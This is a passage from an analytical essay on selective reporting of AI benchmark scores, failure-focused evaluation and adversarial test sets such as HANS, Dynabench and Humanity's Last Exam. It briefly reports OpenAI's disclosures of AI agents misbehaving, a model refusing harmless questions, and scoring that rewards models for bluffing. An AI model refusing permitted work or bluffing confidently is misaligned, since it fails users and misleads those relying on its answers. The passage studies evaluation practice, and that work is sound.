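Treating a missing score as bad news can work when everyone expects to see that score. If buyers assumed the worst about every missing score, any developer with a decent result would have to publish it, and soon only the worst results would be missing. But for most benchmarks, nobody expects a score. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) gathered 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which cover only 10.3% of the possible combinations. With so many scores missing, one more omission is hardly suspicious. Fragmentation therefore makes it easier to conceal bad results, even if all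 of its causes are innocent.

A better way to fill the gaps is to estimate the missing scores from a model's general capability. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, Ho and colleagues' scale of general capability explains 71% of the variation in scores between models on average, so a reader could use it to roughly predict an omitted score. This is probably the best reply to the claim that readers are helpless.

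However, the estimates are least reliable where a model has an unusual strength or weakness. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Developers would most like to leave out unexpectedly low scores, which are also hidden from readers who try to estimate them from a model's other scores.

Estimates are also less accurate if the visible scores are a biased selection. Lin and Lin tested this on an almost complete set of results from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. They first deleted scores at random, then made the deletions depend on how high the scores were. The more the deletions depended on the scores, the worse the remaining data predicted how models would rank on other tasks. Correcting for this would require knowing how developers decide what to report, a process Lin and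 Lin describe as "unidentified".

### Whether anyone decides worse

The claim that selective reporting harms decisions has the weakest evidence of the four. A misleading table can still lead to a correct choice. In the Claude 3 case, Chan objected to the outdated comparison but, after using the models, agreed that Opus was slightly better than any GPT-4 model of the time.

PaLM is a clearer example of harm. Google announced that it beat all publicly available models on many language tasks, and versions of it scored 69.6% on MMLU, against 65% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002. According to Chan, people later came to consider the OpenAI model more useful for most purposes, because it was much better at coding and at working through problems step by step. Anyone who had chosen between them by MMLU score would probably have chosen badly, though the problem comes as much from averaging results as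 from reporting them selectively.

A buyer who chooses the wrong model can often switch cheaply. Selective reporting harms researchers by wasting their work. In *Position*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue that research groups repeat one another's failed experiments because nobody published the first failure. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how much effort it wastes.

Selective reporting could do much more harm when a government or the public has to judge whether a model is dangerous. They often can't run the relevant tests, sometimes because only the developer can use the system, and a wrong decision may be hard to reverse.

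### Publishing more results

A rule against selective reporting could require developers to report every benchmark they ran on the released version of a model, with the settings, and the number of other versions they tested. This would be more practical than publishing everything, because a developer may test thousands of intermediate versions during training, and few readers want all those scores. The developer has already run the benchmarks, so the extra work is mostly in documenting them.

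Publishing so many results could bury the useful ones. Lee, who wants science to publish more failures, warns that a flood of careless failure reports could be worse than the present silence. The danger seems smaller for benchmark scores. Lin and Lin ranked the same models twice, once from ten well-known benchmarks and once from all the usable ones, and compared both rankings with results they had held back. In the larger of their two comparisons, using all the usable benchmarks raised the average correlation with the held-back results from about 0.77 to 0.80. When they removed 38 benchmarks whose scores came from conflicting or unclear set-ups, the gain shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Extra scores seem to help a little, or at least do no harm, provided someone has software to combine them, though human readers would still need a short summary at the top.

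Academics also need somewhere to publish failures. Karl and colleagues recommend special conference tracks and workshops for negative results, by which they mostly mean new methods that don't beat existing ones. Two such workshops were active when they wrote, but an online journal for negative results had become inactive and no other special issue had followed one from 2011.

One objection is that a failure may only mean that the researchers tuned their method badly or made a programming error. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results can also depend on lucky settings. That is true, but a genuine success still shows that at least one version of the method works, whereas a failure rules out only the versions tried. They give a better answer when they suggest that reviewers should ask for a deeper analysis of why a method failed.

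None of this gives a company a reason to publish its bad scores. Karl and colleagues cite economic research suggesting that competitors benefit from publishing negative results only when the competition is not too fierce. Competition among AI developers is probably too fierce for them to benefit.

### Choosing the tests in advance

Researchers can prevent much selective reporting by registering their plan before they see any results, as the psychologists did. According to Karl and colleagues, preregistration has not caught on in machine learning, partly because the field moves so fast. They propose a lighter version in which authors submit their idea and experimental design without results. Reviewers make an initial decision on that basis, and the authors add the results later.

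An AI developer could likewise announce its benchmarks, settings and rival models before testing a new model, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had already run the tests. It could run each benchmark privately in a few hours and register only the ones that went well, whereas a company can hardly run a clinical trial secretly before registering it, because a trial takes years and involves many patients and doctors. Registration would be much more convincing if an outside body kept the questions secret until the plan was public, or ran the tests itself.

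Researchers can also correct for multiple comparisons. If a developer compares two equally good models on ten independent benchmarks, there is about a 40% chance that at least one difference will be significant at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each difference would have to be significant at the 0.5% level. The correction works only if readers know how many tests the developer ran, and selective reporting hides that number.

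Correcting for multiple comparisons can also mislead when a test measures a danger. OpenAI studied whether access to GPT-4 helped students and experts with five stages of making a biological weapon. According to Chan, the experts improved at all five stages, and their total improvement was statistically significant. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate questions, set a threshold five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. Such corrections reduce false alarms but make it easier to miss a real effect, which is probably the worse mistake in a study of weapons. OpenAI could have avoided this choice by naming the combined score as its main measure beforehand.

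### Checking from outside

Independent testers can fill in results that a developer left out, without its cooperation, if the model and the benchmark are both available. They already produce a much more complete set of results than developers do. Lin and Lin compared the developers' grid of results, which was 10.3% full, with one from Artificial Analysis that was 64.2% full but covered only 14 benchmarks.

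The cost of running a benchmark varies widely. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues built GardenBench, a set of about 100 everyday tasks that they run daily on models from seven developers, for less than $50 a run. They cite another project that spent $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks, or about $500 for each pair, and a single test of GPT-6 Astra that cost $26,000. They also cite an estimate that the cost of benchmarking frontier models is rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Cheap tests can be less precise, however. With about 100 tasks, one changed answer moves a score by roughly a point, so it isn't surprising that GardenBench's top three models often swapped places from day to day.

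Outside testing therefore works best for short public tests of released models. It helps less with long agent tasks and does not help with unreleased models or a company's internal studies.

Another approach is to grade companies on how open they are, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index has done since 2023. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues describe the index as an effort to expose and improve disclosure. A low score can embarrass a company that publishes no list of its evaluations. But an index can't establish that a published list is complete, so a company may score well for long documents that leave out its worst results.

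### Results that developers say they cannot share

Developers sometimes have a good reason to withhold a result, because it may contain customers' data or trade secrets, or help someone misuse a model. A common compromise is to show the evidence to an outside reviewer, who then publishes a judgement.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an early example. METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, saw both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended the method to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. To help readers judge how much the redactions mattered, METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

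Reviewers can also disagree with the company in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material METR used, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report.

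A harder case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

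Anthropic let METR publish the striking conclusion but withheld the evidence for it. This probably counts as selective reporting, because evidence about speeding up research is worth withholding only if it shows something that works. Unlike a flattering launch table, though, the omission makes readers more likely to underestimate the evidence than to overestimate it. Anthropic's stated reason is serious if faster AI progress is dangerous, but it also matches the company's commercial interest in keeping useful methods from competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

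METR's involvement partly makes up for the loss. Readers know the conclusion and that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement, and METR depends on what Anthropic chose to show it. A second reviewer with the same access would help. So would a deadline for Anthropic to release the evidence, since research methods lose their commercial value fairly quickly.

### When a company publishes its failures

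A developer can also choose which of its failures to report. In September 2026, OpenAI published reports of six incidents in which its AI agents had misbehaved, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

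OpenAI chose these cases under rules it wrote itself. Publishing them was against its short-term interest, which makes them more credible than a table of high scores. They are good evidence that such incidents happen, but readers can't use them to estimate a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and how many other incidents OpenAI examined and decided not to publish. Without those numbers, 19 cases could mean that the agents misbehave a lot or that OpenAI looks unusually hard for misbehavior. Similarly, a company that published no cases might have safer agents or might not be looking for incidents.

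Some incidents may also be missing because OpenAI has not found them. It rated two of the October cases "critical" but, as Forlini reports, did not discover or disclose them until months later. A rule requiring companies to publish every known failure would not have revealed a case before the company found it. An outside reviewer could help with both problems by counting the failures in a random sample of agent activity, because the company would not control which cases the reviewer examined or how thoroughly.

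## Whether benchmarks should emphasise failures

Even a developer that publishes every result has to decide how much attention to give its model's mistakes. The weaker proposal for giving them more attention is to keep existing benchmarks and report failures beside the average, while the stronger one is to build benchmarks from questions chosen because models get them wrong.

The weak form requires little extra work beyond sorting and describing errors. The strong form changes what the score means, because an average over questions that models tend to fail no longer estimates how they do on ordinary ones. All the usual arguments for emphasising failures support the weak form, but only some support the strong form.

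### Scores near the ceiling

On a 300-question test, scores of 98% and 99% differ by three answers, which is too few to tell two models apart. Developers usually drop a benchmark around this point, assuming most of the remaining errors come from bad questions or wrong answer keys.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked that assumption on fifteen older benchmarks, sampling questions at random from the larger ones. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One removed question, from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty.

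On SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, the cleaning cut the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. The average fell from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K, but only from 16.6 to 15.0 on the Winograd questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to. The assumption was therefore mostly right for SVAMP, half right for GSM8K and wrong for Winograd. Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark, apart from the easiest arithmetic.

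The leftover errors also revealed failure modes that an average score would not show. Gemini 1.5 Pro had answered a question about which of two events happened second by naming the first. Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions like this and found that it and two other models made the same mistake more than 85% of the time, while other models had no trouble. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses and then rounded up to 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

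These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and there is little evidence on how newer ones do on the same fifteen sets. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions one GSM8K question that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets wrong, but describes it as something of a trick question that people miss too. It adds that such mistakes are getting harder to find.

A different set of easy questions provides much better evidence on newer models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% right on a single try. This benchmark is an example of the strong form because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed it, so the scores don't measure how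 often models fail in everyday use. Still, the leading models of late 2026 make some very basic mistakes on it, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image.

The main objection to emphasising failures is that most of a model's apparent errors may be caused by the benchmark. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 of them (63%) to the question or its reference solution, 95 (31%) to the grading software, and only 19 (6%) to the model. In one case, the software gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is equal to it.

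The 6% understates how often the models were wrong. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had missed on every attempt, and even a perfect model would fail every attempt at a question with a wrong answer key. After they removed the flawed questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6-Sol still got about 21% of its attempts wrong. But the objection is sound, especially against the strong form, because choosing questions that models fail also selects for faulty questions. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 groups of questions after auditing them for ambiguity, wrong answers and similar faults, even though people had already solved the original question in each group.

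### Costly and repeated errors

An average gives a misspelled name and a wrong drug dose the same weight. Evaluators could weight errors by the harm they do, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls this impractical for general benchmarks because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. If evaluators report each kind of error separately, a hospital can assign its own weights. This is a good reason for the weak form, which doesn't require anyone to agree on weights.

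Repetition makes small error rates matter more. Suppose an AI agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task. If errors are independent, it completes a 100-step task with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

At a 99.9% success rate per step, the probability of completing the task is about 0.90. A benchmark of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, while the share of completed tasks would more than double.

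This calculation can be too pessimistic for two reasons. First, errors may cluster. If they all fell in the same 1% of tasks, the agent would complete the other 99%. Second, agents can notice and repair mistakes. An agent that repaired 80% of its errors would have an effective success rate of 99.8% per step and would complete about 82% of the tasks. Epoch AI expects AI systems to catch many of their simple slips during larger projects, so it doubts that they matter much in practice.

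Kelly and colleagues' data help to assess clustering. Their 544 questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. They ran every question six times on every model and estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a group four times. The last column below shows what this figure would be if every run had the same independent chance of success.

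| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 | All 16, if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

Errors clearly cluster, since every model did far better than it would have if its errors were independent. Most of the clustering is within single questions, some of which a model fails on nearly every run. Errors on different questions in a group were close to independent. Gemini 4 Carbon answered a typical question correctly on all four runs 93.8% of the time. If questions were independent, it would answer all four questions in a group correctly on every run 77.4% of the time (0.938⁴). It actually did so 80.5% of the time.

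So the 37% is probably a fair estimate for an agent that takes 100 different steps and can't correct itself. It is too low for a job that repeats one step on the same kind of input, where the agent will tend to succeed every time or fail every time. These were single questions, though, and a real agent's early mistakes can make later steps harder. Kelly and colleagues cite work by Rabanser and others in which agents' consistency improved more slowly than their accuracy.

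Long tasks are also the best argument for the strong form. A model that answers 100 ordinary questions without a mistake could still have an error rate of up to about 3% (at 95% confidence), and at 3% per step it would complete only 5% of 100-step tasks. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions without an error. When failures are this rare, finding them by testing situations where someone expects them takes far fewer questions than random sampling.

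### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that is unsure will therefore score higher on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that training models to do well on such tests also trains them to bluff.

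Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. The evaluator chooses a confidence threshold t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that has probability p of being right can expect to earn

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a model that wants the highest score should follow the instruction.

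With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which is a slip. United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* has the correct figure.) At 80% confidence, a model should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should answer "I don't know". Setting t to 0 gives ordinary accuracy, and setting it to 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points.

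Models differ widely in how often they guess, and the most capable ones are not the most cautious. Artificial Analysis tests models' factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience and measures, among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Astra had the highest rate of these four, even though it ranked second on the firm's index of overall ability, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

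The pattern was similar in the spring. According to Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 led the index with 60 points, against 57 each for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But its guessing rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Opus and 50% for Gemini. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43%, or about 37% of the whole test. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it would have scored −54 per 100 questions. A model with the same accuracy that guessed only 36% of the time would have scored +11. These scores assume that neither model would have changed its behaviour if told about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to test whether models do change.

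The guessing rate is not useful by itself, because a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. A model can also be too cautious. If a programmer can run tests on an AI's code, or a computer can check its proof, a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds, whereas the user may miss out on a solution if the model declines to answer. No single penalty for wrong answers therefore suits all uses. Kalai and colleagues accept that any confidence threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but point out that if the instructions state it, evaluators can test the same model at several thresholds and see whether it adjusts.

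This argument counts against the strong form. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the mainstream benchmarks that developers already care about, rather than add more tests for hallucination (a model's confident falsehoods). They repeat the proposal in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). If a model learns to admit ignorance, it will do better on a special hallucination test and worse on every leaderboard that gives credit for lucky guesses. They contrast this with the habit of starting replies with "Certainly", which one dedicated test can address because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. In general, a separate failure test seems to be enough when fixing the failure doesn't lower scores on other benchmarks. Otherwise, the scoring of those benchmarks has to change as well.

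### What developers learn from failures

Developers need more than the average score to decide what to fix, partly because some errors are unfinished replies rather than wrong answers. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave models from two Chinese families, Qwen and DeepSeek, competition mathematics problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply. Of 450 replies from Qwen models, 49 hit the limit before giving an answer, compared with 5 of 300 from DeepSeek. When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for the DeepSeek models, no reply ran out of space. An ordinary benchmark would have marked all the unfinished replies wrong. An engineer who knew they were unfinished could try a longer limit before spending money on teaching the model more mathematics.

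Kelly and colleagues' breakdown is useful in the same way. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its rate of success on all 16 answers fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision. More reasoning therefore does little to fix its mistakes with images. Claude Opus 5.5 had a different problem, losing 4.4 points because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

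Even errors on very hard questions can be simple to describe. Ansari and colleagues studied 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol still mostly failed after their corrections. On one, the model correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. On others, it applied a correct result where it doesn't hold. More training in physics facts would probably not have helped with either kind of error.

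Describing an error doesn't explain it. "Miscounted the objects" could mean that the model didn't see one of them or lost count, which may need different fixes. Labels for the causes of errors can also be unreliable. Kelly and colleagues had an AI model assign a cause after reading one failed reply for each model and question, and a second AI model agreed on the cause 84% of the time. That agreement is high enough to establish that vision is the main problem, but too low to settle small differences between categories.

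A developer can study its model's failures privately, so this argument gives less reason to publish them. Publication mainly helps people outside the company, such as researchers without access to its logs, and may or may not lead the company to fix the failures.

### The case for averages

If the test questions resemble a user's own, the average score estimates how often the model will succeed for that user, with a margin of error that anyone can calculate. A list of failures can't provide this estimate because, as with the incidents that OpenAI published, there is no obvious total number of attempts to divide the failures by.

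Without a denominator, striking failures can badly mislead. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a mistake by a leading AI would look absurd, and a reader who saw only the mistakes might conclude that the models are much worse than people at simple tasks. But when four people tried each of the 136 original questions without tools, they got 90.8% right on average. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher than that on a single try. The comparison even favours the people, since the researchers kept only originals that at least three of the four had solved, and kept questions that earlier models had failed. (The kinds of mistake did differ. People were best at the vision questions, where the models were worst.)

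Averages also make models comparable. There is no agreed way to weigh different kinds of failure against each other, so it is hard to judge from two lists of failures whether a model that miscounts objects is better or worse than one that misreads charts. The weights in an average are often just as hard to defend, since they depend on which questions the benchmark's builder happened to include. But the evaluator applies the same weights to every model and fixes them before seeing the results, whereas someone who weighs the failures after reading both lists can choose weights that favour either model.

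Finally, averages show progress that a list of failures can hide. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 6.2% at its release in 2021 to 94.8% in the figures that Vendrow and colleagues collected, but an evaluator could have filled a page with failures at either score. A benchmark that keeps replacing solved questions with new ones that models fail has the same problem. Its scores may stay low for years while the models improve a great deal, so someone also has to run the old questions to measure the improvement.

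These are strong reasons to keep publishing averages, but they don't justify publishing only averages. The weak form avoids most of the conflict because evaluators can publish information about failures alongside the average.

### Choosing what to report

The most useful addition depends on the decision a reader has to make. Slice scores suit a buyer who knows what kind of work the model will do. In Kelly and colleagues' results, for example, Gemini 4 Hydrogen got all 16 answers right on 93.3% of mathematical and rule-following question groups and 47.9% of vision groups, while GPT-6.1 Terra did so on 86.6% and 71.4%. A company that works with images should clearly prefer Terra, while one that works only with text has some reason to prefer Hydrogen, though the margins of error on the mathematical groups overlap considerably.

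Worst-case scores suit regulators and others who assess risk, but they need careful handling because the lowest of many noisy scores is too low, for the same reason that the highest is too high. Suppose a model answers every kind of question correctly 90% of the time, and an evaluator divides 1,000 questions into 20 slices of 50. Each slice score has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, and the lowest of 20 draws falls on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The worst slice would score about 82%, even though the model has no weak spot. Before acting on a bad slice, the evaluator should test the model on new questions of the same kind.

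Repeated-run reliability suits people who want to automate a task without checking each result. Kelly and colleagues use two measures with confusingly similar names. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If a model succeeds c times in n runs, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

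where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that gets a question right on five of six runs has an average of 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of those runs include a success, while its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. A mathematician who can check proofs by computer should look at pass@4, since one good attempt is enough. A company that lets an agent issue refunds overnight should look at pass^4.

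For readers with no specific use in mind, such as journalists or officials following the field, an average score with a short failure report is probably best. The report should give the number of wrong answers, refusals and unfinished replies, and the most common kinds of error with their counts. It should also include a few randomly chosen examples, since the most dramatic ones are rarely typical.

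Evaluators who write such reports will recheck the apparent errors, and they have to do this equally for every model, which Yang and Hou did not. Under automatic marking, the DeepSeek models in their comparison trailed the Qwen models by 7.9 points in mathematics. Three AI judges then reviewed a selection of the answers marked wrong. Yang and Hou accepted only unanimous verdicts, and DeepSeek ended up leading by 6.9 points. But the judges had reviewed 70 of DeepSeek's 75 apparent errors and only 24 of Qwen's 77, partly because Yang and Hou no longer had Qwen's full replies. DeepSeek therefore had far more chances to gain points, so these figures don't show which family was better.

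## Test sets that people write or select to expose failures

The strong form of failure-focused evaluation needs questions that models are likely to get wrong. A benchmark builder can guess at a weakness and write questions to test it, pay people to fool a particular model, or start with a large pool of questions and keep the ones that models miss. Builders can also collect failures that users have found on their own.

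### Guessing at a shortcut

A model can answer many questions correctly with a shortcut, a rule of thumb that usually works. A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can write questions for which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. A model that relies on it will fail those questions, even if it does very well on an ordinary benchmark.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS this way in 2019. It tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models answered "yes" whenever the two sentences shared most of their words, so they wrote pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. They also included similar pairs where the second sentence does follow. The models they tested mostly answered "yes" to both kinds.

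A year later, Ribeiro and colleagues turned this approach into a general method called CheckList, with three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples to check one ability, such as recognizing that "The food was not good" is negative. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "The staff were rude" to a review shouldn't make the model rate it as more positive.

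Invariance tests alter problems without changing the correct answers, so the builder can reuse the old answer key. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes one based on a graduate economics exam. Adding a red herring to the problems lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, yet the models rated the altered problems as, if anything, easier than the originals.

To make contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020, experts make small edits to existing test items, usually so that the correct answer changes. A model that still gives the same answer after such a change has probably missed the detail that changed the correct answer.

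Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, used such pairs to study a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. The company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models, and only five answered correctly every time.

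The suspected shortcut is to recommend walking whenever the distance is short. To test this, Li and colleagues gave seven open models the car-wash question at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and measured how strongly each model favoured "walk" over "drive". They did the same for trips to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that applied the unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash would favour driving there at any distance. Instead, every model's preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both trips. Six of the seven recommended walking for short distances and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

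The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving to the car wash at every distance, but mostly because it leaned towards driving in general. It only slightly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

A model can pass a test set built around one suspected shortcut by following a different shortcut that happens to give the right answers. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, which has 100 everyday scenarios in two versions. In the first, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option. In the second, a small edit removes that requirement, so the tempting option becomes correct. For example, someone walking to the car wash to buy a gift card doesn't need the car.

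Let p_A be how often a model chooses the demanding option (such as driving) when the requirement applies, and p_R how often it does so when the requirement doesn't apply. The score is the difference, which Li and colleagues call selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always chose the demanding option would score 100% on a test containing only the first versions, but its selectivity would be 0. Claude Opus 4.6 got all the first versions right, ranking first of ten models on them. It also chose the demanding option unnecessarily 18% of the time, so its selectivity was 0.82, which ranked fourth. GPT-5.4 got 92% of the first versions right and chose the demanding option unnecessarily 31% of the time, for a selectivity of 0.61. The corresponding rates for the human raters were 96.5% and 9.8%.

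*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests for similar failures but without the second versions. Its 100 questions fall into 20 categories, each designed around one kind of trap. One question asks whether a person whose internet connection is down should google the problem or call their provider. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest, at 80.3%, but BrainBench can't show how much of that score came from a general habit of avoiding the obvious answer.

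A set like this also can't reveal a weakness that nobody thought of. Adversarial collection is meant to address this by having many people guess where a model will fail.

### Paying people to fool a model

In adversarial collection, a writer types a test item and the target model answers it straight away. If the model gets it wrong, the writer may explain why, and other people check the writer's answer. If the model gets it right, the writer tries again. The builder usually pays a bonus or prize for items that the model gets wrong and that pass the check.

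Suppose the target model labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. A writer might try "I'd happily eat here again if every other restaurant burned down." If the model labels it positive but other people agree it is negative, the writer has found a failure.

Adversarial NLI, which Nie and colleagues released in 2020, used this method for the same task as HANS. Writers received a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and had to write a sentence for which that answer was correct but the model chose a different one. The first of three rounds used a single model, and the second and third used groups of stronger models trained partly on items from earlier rounds.

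Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) report in *Dynabench* that crowd workers fooled the target models less than 10% of the time in the later rounds, counting only errors that other people had verified. Even so, leading models of the time got no more than 50% on the items from rounds two and three, though they could score over 90% on older datasets for the task.

Dynabench itself was a website where researchers could keep running such rounds. It started with four tasks:

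| Task | Rounds | Items collected | Verified model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Detecting hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing the tasks because the target models and the writers' interfaces differed. The hate speech project also hired and trained its own analysts, who were probably better at fooling models than casual workers. The rate in the first row is hard to reconcile with the rate of under 10% in Adversarial NLI's later rounds, which that row seems to include. The two figures may count attempts differently.

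Adversarial collection is expensive. An item for Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for a validated item in two ordinary datasets for the same task. The cost rises as models improve, because more attempts to fool them fail. A writer who succeeds one time in ten has to write ten items for each one the builder keeps. The method is still in use. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still get wrong.

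Adversarially collected items typically reflect one target model's quirks and a few writers' favourite tricks. Writers have good reason to reuse a trick that works, so a set of thousands of items may contain far fewer distinct failures. Kiela and colleagues suggest using several different models as targets. For the task of judging reviews, they also had writers edit real reviews, which produced more varied results than writing sentences from scratch.

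Writers may also drift towards items that confuse people as well as models. Kiela and colleagues cite an earlier project, "Beat the AI", in which writers spent longer on each successful item as the target models got stronger, and human accuracy on the items fell. Some of the extra difficulty probably came from bad or obscure wording.

### Keeping only what models miss

Adversarial filtering doesn't require new writing if a large pool of items already exists. AFLite, a method that Le Bras and colleagues published in 2020, removes items that are suspiciously easy to predict. It works as follows:

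1. Train a language model on a small part of the pool, then discard that part. Use the model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining items at random into a training group and a test group. Train a very simple classifier on the first group and run it on the second. Repeat this many times with new splits.
3. Score each item by how often the classifier got it right when it was in the test group. An item that was in the test group 40 times and that the classifier got right 36 times scores 0.9.
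4. Remove the highest-scoring items above a chosen threshold, and start again from step 2. Stop when few items exceed the threshold or the pool reaches its minimum size.

The simple classifier can't do much reasoning, so an item it nearly always gets right probably contains a giveaway, such as a word that mostly appears with one answer. AFLite differs slightly from filtering in general because it removes items that a weak classifier can predict, rather than everything a strong model can solve.

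For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) invited experts to submit very difficult questions and offered $500,000 in prizes. One sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Before submission, the researchers tested each question on four strong models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1), and they also tested text-only questions on two more OpenAI models. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might have been a guess.

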